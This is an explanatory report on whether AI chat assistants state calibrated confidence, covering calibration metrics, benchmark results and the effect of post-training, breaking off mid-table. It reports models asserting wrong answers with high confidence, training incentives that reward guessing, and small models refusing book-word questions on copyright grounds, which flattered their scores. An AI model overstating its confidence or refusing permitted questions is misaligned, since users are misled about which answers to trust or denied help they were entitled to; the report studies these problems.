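# Are AI chat assistants ready to state how confident they are?

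## What would make an assistant's stated confidence good enough to rely on?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get some answers wrong. Stated confidence, which researchers also call verbalized confidence, is what an assistant says about how likely its answer is to be right. It can be a number ("80% sure") or a hedge such as "probably" or "I am not certain". If stated confidence tracked how often the assistant was right, a user could act on the firm answers and check the doubtful ones.

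When the British consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT "Do I need travel insurance?", the chatbot replied that insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen states. The law requires it only of people who travel on a visa, which UK residents do not need. Microsoft's Copilot told the group that passengers can always claim a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed, which is also false. A traveler would almost have to know the rules already to spot either mistake. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that obvious hallucinations (plausible-sounding falsehoods from a language model) are easy to catch, while confidently wrong answers go unnoticed. Errors are also harder to notice when many other answers are correct. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots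 every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but some presented outdated facts as current, or gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

Models seldom warn readers of such errors. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), once in full and once with a key piece of information missing. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. Errors were probably more common than in ordinary use because half the prompts lacked key information, and the models were told to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. Even so, a reader could infer very little from the absence of a hedge.

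A missing warning matters because people tend to drop their own doubts once an AI has answered. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi. With AI advice, participants' accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, their confidence rose from 30% to 76%, and the share who withheld judgment fell from 44% to 3%. The researchers chose questions that AI models typically get wrong, such as the color of a team's uniform in a film, so these figures don't show the average effect of AI advice.

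### Where confidence can be read

Stated confidence is one of three signals that researchers use. Another sits inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, get the probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

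$$P(\text{answer}) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_T$$

Here $r_1$ is the probability the model gave to the first token after reading the question, $r_2$ is the probability it gave to the second token once the first was in place, and so on to the end. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root. A deeper problem is that the formula gives the probability of a string of words, while the user cares about a claim. "1961" and "August 4, 1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born, and the model's probability is split between them. Commercial services also frequently withhold these probabilities from outsiders, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Bench*, a test of 15 leading models.

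The remaining signal is agreement across repeated answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing, which a user could not tell from one reply alone. However, a model can also repeat a mistake. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) makes the general point that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

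In practice, the three signals overlap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extracts all of them from the same replies: the number the model writes, the probabilities it gave to each digit it could have written there, and a majority vote over several replies, with the average stated number in the majority group as the confidence. There is also no settled ranking. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one comparison in which stated confidence beat sampled probabilities, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement among replies beat stated confidence. It finds that the best signal can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

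Someone using a chat window can't see most of this. They could regenerate a reply ten times and compare the results, but otherwise they have only the text of the reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. So evidence of a useful signal in the model is encouraging for researchers, but it doesn't show that the user receives that signal.

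### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Whether a reply expresses any doubt depends heavily on post-training, all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Before that stage, the model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the untuned model Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant by three main methods. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests and good replies. Preference tuning moves the model toward replies that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers build a second model to predict human preferences and train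 the first toward replies that the second scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an openly published model, whose chat version went through instruction tuning, then a form of preference tuning that learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies, then RLVR.

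This recipe rewards an honest "I don't know" only if the developers arrange for it. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Developers who tune a model to do well on these tests therefore encourage it to guess when it is unsure.

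### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. One wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show that an assistant is miscalibrated, because a calibrated assistant would get one in five of those answers wrong.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

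$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

A perfect score is 0. The result depends somewhat on how the researcher draws the bins.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Its common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where a tie counts as half:

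$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded scored 0.56.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

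$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an assistant gets its best (lowest) expected score by stating its true belief. Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the assistant states $p$. The expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = q$, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. The second term gives the 0.1875 that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as a yardstick, which is the expected score (0.25 × 0.75) of a pure guesser who states 25% on four-option questions.

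Three hypothetical assistants each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right. Assistant A states 60% confidence in every answer. Assistant B states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% in the other 50, of which 15 are right. Assistant C states 95% confidence in every answer.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
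| B | 90% on 50, 30% on 50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 95% on all 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

B's AUROC comes from pairing each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 75, and the two tie in 750. Adding half the ties to the 1,575 gives 1,950 out of 2,400.

A is perfectly calibrated but almost useless. Its user knows that four answers in ten are wrong but not which ones, so they can only check all 100 or none. B's user can trust the 90% answers and check the other 50, which include 35 of the 40 errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a case like A to argue that calibration alone is too weak a goal, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense concede that a model can push its ECE toward zero by always stating its average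 accuracy. Some real models resemble C. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

The Brier scores in the table start from 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the score of an assistant that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. C is 35 points too confident, which adds 0.35² and brings its score to 0.3625. B's two groups each have an accuracy 30 points away from the overall average, which subtracts 0.3² and brings its score to 0.15. The starting figure depends on how hard the questions are, so comparing Brier scores across tests can mislead. An assistant that gets 90% of an easier set right and always states 90% would score 0.09, which is better than B's score even though it has no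 discrimination, meaning its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about which property matters more. Yona and colleagues put discrimination first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment because it measures only the order of the scores. An assistant that stated 96% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC, but its users would still believe nearly everything it told them. Good ordering may be enough for a program that sorts answers automatically, because an engineer can set the cutoff at 95.5%. A person reading a single reply has no such cutoff, so chat assistants seem to need both properties.

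How much discrimination an assistant needs depends on what it does when it is unsure. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, across various ways of measuring confidence. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and declines its least confident answers until errors fall to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.71, it discards 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85 it loses about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95. These figures apply to an assistant that withholds answers it doubts. An assistant that instead gives the answer with an accurate confidence, such as 40%, keeps the information and lets the user decide whether to rely on it, which is much of the reason for stating confidence.

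### Faithfulness

Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with the truth. Faithfulness compares the confidence a model expresses with its intrinsic confidence, which is how consistently the model gives the same answer when someone asks the question repeatedly. Yona and colleagues measure the intrinsic confidence of an assertion $A$ by drawing $k$ further answers and counting the number $m$ that contradict it:

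$$\text{intrinsic confidence} = \frac{k - m}{k}$$

Intrinsic confidence is compared with decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would assign to the assertion being true based only on its wording. In practice, another language model acts as the reader. The faithfulness of a reply is 1 minus the average gap between the two measures over all its assertions.

The birthday case illustrates the calculation, though three replies are too few for a serious estimate. Each date agrees with itself and contradicts the other two, so its intrinsic confidence is about one third. A date given without a hedge reads as nearly certain, so the gap between the two is about two thirds and faithfulness is about one third. If the reply had been "possibly 15 June, but that is little more than a guess", its wording would have roughly matched the instability of the answer, and it would have scored close to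 1 even though the date was still wrong.

Faithfulness is easier to aim for because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it is also a weaker guarantee. A model that gives the same false answer every time, in firm words, is perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and think only more knowledge will fix them. They propose reserving the word "hallucination" for wrong answers given without any sign of doubt. By that definition, such an honest mistake is still a hallucination, and its faithfulness doesn't help a user who acts on it.

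### Tests of readiness

For stated confidence to be something an ordinary user can rely on, an assistant would have to pass all of these tests:

1. Its numbers match its accuracy, at high and low confidence alike.
2. Its numbers separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to show a user what to check.
3. Its hedges are faithful, with firm wording on stable answers and doubtful wording on unstable ones.
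4. All this holds on unfamiliar topics, in long answers (where it is hard even to score what is right) and through a conversation.
5. Users understand the number or the hedge and act sensibly on it.
6. Accuracy and helpfulness do not suffer.

The last test is needed because an assistant could easily pass the others and still be useless. One that declined everything except arithmetic, for example, would make few confident errors. Yona and colleagues likewise want researchers to check whether teaching a model to refuse obscure questions also makes it evasive on familiar ones, or worse at coding and creative work.

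Whether an assistant understands why it is unsure is a separate test, because a percentage leaves out the reason. Sadi and colleagues cut a question about Geronimo down to "Of which tribe was this chief?" A reply of "Apache, 20% sure" would be honest about the odds, but it would be more helpful to ask which chief the user meant. The models asked for clarification on about a third of such prompts and answered nearly all the rest as if nothing were missing. When a model is unsure because it lacks knowledge, asking the user won't help, but a search might.

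The pass mark for these tests depends on what the assistant is used for. An error rate that is acceptable in a pub quiz would be too high for questions about drug doses. An assistant that passed only on short factual questions would already be of some use to people who mostly ask those.

People disagree about whether to press developers to meet such a standard. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the published reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They want developers to report calibration now wherever answers are easy to check, while research continues on open-ended answers. The opposing argument is that demanding calibrated assistants is premature until the research problem is solved, because developers cannot be expected to supply what nobody yet knows how to build.

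## How accurate are today's models when asked how sure they are?

On short questions with checkable answers, the best models of 2026 give fairly accurate confidence percentages when asked. Other models give almost every answer a confidence above 90%, whether it is right or wrong. Results also vary a lot between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated in one study and about 16 points overconfident in another.

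### Fifteen models and one volunteer

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, has 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote them by hand, and the team keeps them private so that models can't train on them. A quarter of the questions require spatial reasoning, such as working out where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Another quarter require precise arithmetic, and another ask for a particular word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The rest are practically unknowable, like the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered every question three times, choosing one of four options and giving a probability from 0 to 100 that its choice was right.

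Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from pure guessing. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer effectively tied with the two best models, whose scores varied from run to run by more than the 0.002 difference.

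The guessing baseline is a slightly odd comparison, because a guesser gets only a quarter of the answers right and the models got most of them right. A fairer baseline is the score each model would have earned by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. That score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
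|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this comparison, the volunteer did best, with percentages that cut the score by about half. Those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cut their scores by 44% and 28%. Gemini's good score came more from getting more answers right. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the guessing baseline, but its percentages were still somewhat informative. The percentages from the last three models in the table had no net benefit, and Flash-Lite's were much worse than a constant percentage would have been. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's percentages were either close to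 25% or between 80% and 100%.

Some of the leaders' success probably comes from telling the four kinds of question apart. Nearly every model did well on the arithmetic, and the models mostly stated 25% confidence on the unknowable questions. A model could discriminate fairly well on the whole set just by giving each kind of question its own confidence level, even if it could not identify which of its arithmetic answers were wrong. Ordinary users' questions are harder to sort into such distinct kinds.

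Larger models tended to do better. In each pair of Claude or Gemini models from the same generation, the larger one had the lower Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.103, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.145. Scores also improved over time, with successive versions of Claude Opus scoring 0.191, 0.149 and 0.103. But Flash-Lite, the worst model in the test, was one of Google's newest.

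The effect of reasoning effort, meaning how much a model works through a problem before answering, is less clear. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its low setting, 0.117 on standard and 0.121 on high. Moderate reasoning seemed to help and more did not, although these gaps are not much larger than the variation between runs. Two smaller models, GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133), also beat GPT-5 on its low setting, but refusals may have improved their scores. Nano gave no usable answer 19% of the time and Mini 12%, often citing copyright when the question asked for a word from a book. The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which is penalized much less than a confident error.

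ConfidenceBench is small, all its questions are in English and multiple choice, and a single volunteer can't represent people in general. It is good evidence that some models can state useful probabilities under these conditions, but it doesn't show how they would do on open questions, where they have no four options to choose from.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on how hard the test is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using an analysis plan they had set in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This average combines overconfidence on some questions with underconfidence on others. On logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam,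 GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on average and got 36% right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, it was less confident, at 79%, but got 93% right.

Logic puzzles differ from reading questions in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. A model learns the sex of an American and an age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at which the person will die, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from official US life tables. For a person of age $a$, a guess of $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

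$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. The sum is the chance of dying at an age inside the margin. Most calibration tests can only be scored on groups of answers, but LifeEval has a correct probability for every question.

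With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Psychologists have long known that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that responds only partly to difficulty, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier. If so, subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would fix the average but make confidence on easy questions even less accurate.

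The models differed greatly in how well they adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the question. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as it should when questions get harder, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, had a slope of 0.996. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the six ordinary chat models. Their calibration error was also lower, at 0.037 compared with 0.150. Both groups guessed the age at death about equally well, so these differences came almost entirely from the confidence they stated.

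Some of this may come from memory, because the life tables are public and more than 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of drawing on their exact values. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that reasoning helps, because its replies showed almost no such signs. On the 692 replies with none, its calibration error was 0.037, less than half of GPT-4o's on a similar subset. The hard-easy effect also persisted when the researchers removed the suspect replies.

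The study left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the researchers had not planned how to score them. This matters for ordinary chat because tests of numerical confidence can miss replies in which a model expresses doubt in words.

### How the question changes the number

Researchers have several ways to ask a model for a numerical confidence estimate. ConfidenceBench asks for the answer and its probability together. Michael and colleagues usually had models reason first, and on multiple-choice questions they asked for a probability for every option. Another method is to show the model an answer in a second prompt and ask how likely that answer is to be right.

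Two studies from 2023 shaped much of this work. Katherine Tian and colleagues asked for a best guess and a probability in one prompt, and found the stated numbers better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Miao Xiong and colleagues compared prompting and sampling strategies. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarize the results, stated confidence was often too high but tended to improve in more capable models. The methods from both studies are still in use, but developers have long since replaced the models tested, so the findings are now mainly of historical interest.

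Small changes in how the question is worded can greatly change the confidence a model states. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked nine models how confident they were in their answers, using seven wordings that should have meant the same thing. Some changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, or 0 to 10), some replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", and some offered phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". For one GPT-4o answer, about a children's television series, stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the wording. That was an extreme case, but across the nine models, stated confidence was more sensitive to wording than any of the four other confidence measures tested. Larger models such as GPT-4o generally varied less than small ones. These are older models, and the newest ones may not vary as much.

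A model's stated confidence can be steady without being accurate. When Xia and colleagues asked a large Mistral model who won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, it gave the wrong name and stated between 80% and 100% confidence under every wording of the prompt. Asked the genre of *Amen*, a sitcom, the same model gave several different answers, including drama and reggae, and stated at least 85% confidence in each. Its stated confidence seems to have depended more on the question, or on a general tendency to state high numbers, than on the answer.

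*Same Answer, Different Confidence* found a similar weakness in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers put either a correct answer or a plausible wrong one where the model's own answer would go, then let the model write the probability that it was correct. On average, the models gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than the wrong one. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong one more in 22%. Replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points, about twice the difference between correct and wrong answers.

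How overconfident a model looks also depends on how its answers are marked. When the same researchers accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, instead of also accepting answers that contained it or were contained in it, measured accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average. The models' replies and stated percentages hadn't changed, so their apparent overconfidence rose by the same amount.

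Comparisons between stated confidence and token probabilities are even less reliable. The team kept every answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. This change reversed which signal had the lower calibration error in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, which may help explain why earlier comparisons disagreed.

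The ConfidenceBench prompt includes a hint: it defines 25 as a random guess among the four options, and 25 is close to the right number for an unknowable question. The strongest models were, if anything, underconfident on those questions, the opposite of what happened on the hardest part of LifeEval. The hint is a likely reason for the difference, though the two tests also differ in other ways. A person who types a question into a chat window gives no such hint and would first have to think of asking for a percentage.

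### The newest models

Most of the models above are no longer their developers' best, and some newer ones do much better. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports models' confidence in spotting AI-generated faces. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below. Their Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.073 and 0.070, better than the June best of 0.098. They were weaker at discrimination, which the study measures by how far confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They scored only 8.5 and 9.3 points, though this was still higher than any model's score in June.

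GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on a different task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its answers fell in the 90–100% range, so its stated confidence would give users very little help in deciding which ones to check. Claude Fable 5 did better. When the evidence was easy to find, its confidence averaged about 92% and its accuracy about 89%. When the evidence was buried, its confidence fell to about 88% but its accuracy fell further, to about 81%, another example of the hard-easy effect.

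Fable 5's stated confidence was also useful for judging individual answers. With easy evidence, 95% of the answers it gave at 90% confidence or more were right, compared with 65% of those at 80–89%. A user could reasonably treat a stated confidence of 85% from this model as a reason to check the answer, although only 20 answers fell in the 80–89% range.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had models judge whether texts contained hallucinations. On average, GPT-6 Luna's confidence was 18 points above its accuracy and GPT-6 Sol's was 16 points above, with calibration errors of 0.187 and 0.157 respectively. A judge's confidence score is not always a percentage that the model wrote out, so these figures may not apply to the confidence levels a chat user would read. Across the judging models compared, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence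 and the choice of model only 15%, so no single figure can describe how well calibrated a model is.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a related study of models as judges, found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave verdicts that fit their stated confidence better than their predecessors did. This is an improvement in consistency and doesn't show that the verdicts were more often right.

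The longest public record of stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, most entries have a calibration error next to their accuracy. The error resembles ECE, except that it squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b)^2}$$

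When the exam came out in early 2025, models typically got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80%. The most accurate entry on the leaderboard now gets 54.8% right, with an error of 39%. Higher accuracy alone could explain the lower error. A model that stated 94% confidence on every question would have an error of 84% if it got 10% right, and 39% if it got 55% right. The second entry is more encouraging because it gets 46.5% right with an error of 20%, so its average stated confidence can be no higher than about 67%. The third entry has almost the same accuracy as the second but an error of 51%, which is what a model would get by stating about 97% every time.

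These errors are far larger than those on ConfidenceBench. Claude Opus 4.6, which tied for the best Brier score there and was slightly underconfident, has an error of 46% on Humanity's Last Exam. The main reason is probably that the organizers kept only questions that several leading models had failed, and models are most overconfident on questions of this kind. Mistakes in the answer key may add to the error. FutureHouse, a research organization, suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong, so it looks overconfident. The leaderboard is therefore a better guide to how models behave at the edge of their knowledge than to how they answer everyday questions.

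There is even less evidence for the most capable public models. On HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. A search found no calibration figures for these three models on this exam or any other test, though the developers' technical documents may contain some. A low calibration error would also be less informative at these levels of accuracy than it was when models scored lower. If a model as accurate as Fable 5.2 stated 95% confidence on every HLE-Diamond question, it would be off by only about 15 points, even though its stated confidence would not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

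## Does turning a language model into an assistant damage its calibration?

Turning a language model into an assistant usually damages its calibration. A model that has only learned to predict text tends to have well-calibrated token probabilities, and post-training makes them overconfident. When a model states its confidence as a percentage, that percentage is poorly calibrated even before post-training, and it usually gets worse afterward. Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training causes the damage, but they have reversed much of it in small models.

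### Why predicting text produces calibrated probabilities

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model reads a huge collection of text and receives a penalty at each token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a token follows some passage in a share $q$ of cases and the model gives it probability $p$, the average penalty for predicting whether it comes next is

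$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The average penalty is smallest when the model's probability matches the actual frequency ($p=q$). Suppose "Tuesday" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time. A model that gives it 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that gives it 95% has an average penalty of 0.93, because the penalty is so large when another word follows. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so training pushes the model toward probabilities that match the text.

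Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to whole passages. They consider multiplying the probability of every passage above some probability threshold by a common factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the model gave those passages too much probability overall, a factor below 1 would reduce the penalty, and training should already have made that improvement. The argument guarantees only a weak kind of calibration, at a single threshold. A model that had learned nothing and gave every passage the same probability would also meet this standard.

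Some of the calibration that post-training removes is not worth keeping. A model calibrated in this sense matches its training text, which can be false. If many documents repeat a myth, the model gives the myth a high probability. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that even perfect training data would not prevent errors. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when it generates text. An assistant that replied "I don't know" would avoid those errors, but its probabilities would no longer match the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a good assistant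 should be poorly calibrated in this narrow sense.

Experiments mostly support the theory. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested Pythia, a family of eight open models trained on the same text. All eight had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 when predicting the next token. On exam questions they did little better than chance, but the larger models had lower calibration errors because they gave their answers lower probabilities.

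Pretrained models can also be well calibrated when answering questions, depending on the format. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's largest pretrained model at the time, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that listed lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

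### The early evidence about post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included two calibration plots (reprinted by Kalai and colleagues) for multiple-choice questions. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often each was right, but afterward they matched much less closely. The plots compare the pretrained model with the model after reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much each step in between contributed to the change.

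Anthropic's researchers had seen similar damage a year earlier, and found that a simple adjustment could repair most of it. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model after RLHF and found its probabilities far too extreme. They then adjusted its temperature, a setting $T$ that makes a set of probabilities more or less even:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T=2.5$, a model that gave one option 97% and the other three 1% each would give them about 68% and 11% each. The top option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The same temperature largely fixed calibration on three different tests, which suggests that RLHF had made the model's probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature adjustment could not undo.

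Zhu and colleagues found that most of the harm to calibration came before RLHF, during instruction tuning, and that RLHF did no significant further harm. They put LLaMA-7B, a small pretrained model from Meta, through both steps and measured its token probabilities along the way. The harm generally grew with each pass through the instruction-tuning data. It was worst with Alpaca, a set of examples that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 seed tasks. Examples written by thousands of volunteers did less harm, perhaps because they were more varied. The researchers could also limit the harm with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

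That last result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used LoRA for the RLHF stage to save computing power, and their own experiments showed that LoRA protects calibration. They also used preferences from GPT-4 instead of people. A full-scale RLHF run might have done more damage, so the study is better evidence that instruction tuning harms calibration than that RLHF is harmless.

Later work has not settled the question. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models with their pretrained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They attribute most of the damage to "instruction tuning", but they use the term for all post-training, so their comparison can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of RLHF either. It does separate the effect of post-training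 from that of the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. On average, post-training added 13.1 points to the ECE of the token probabilities, and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively.

### Stated confidence was poor to begin with

The same study also asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options, which lets us compare the damage to the two signals. The table gives the ECE for each pretrained model and for its assistant version with the chat template.

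| Model | Token probabilities, pretrained | Token probabilities, assistant | Stated percentages, pretrained | Stated percentages, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
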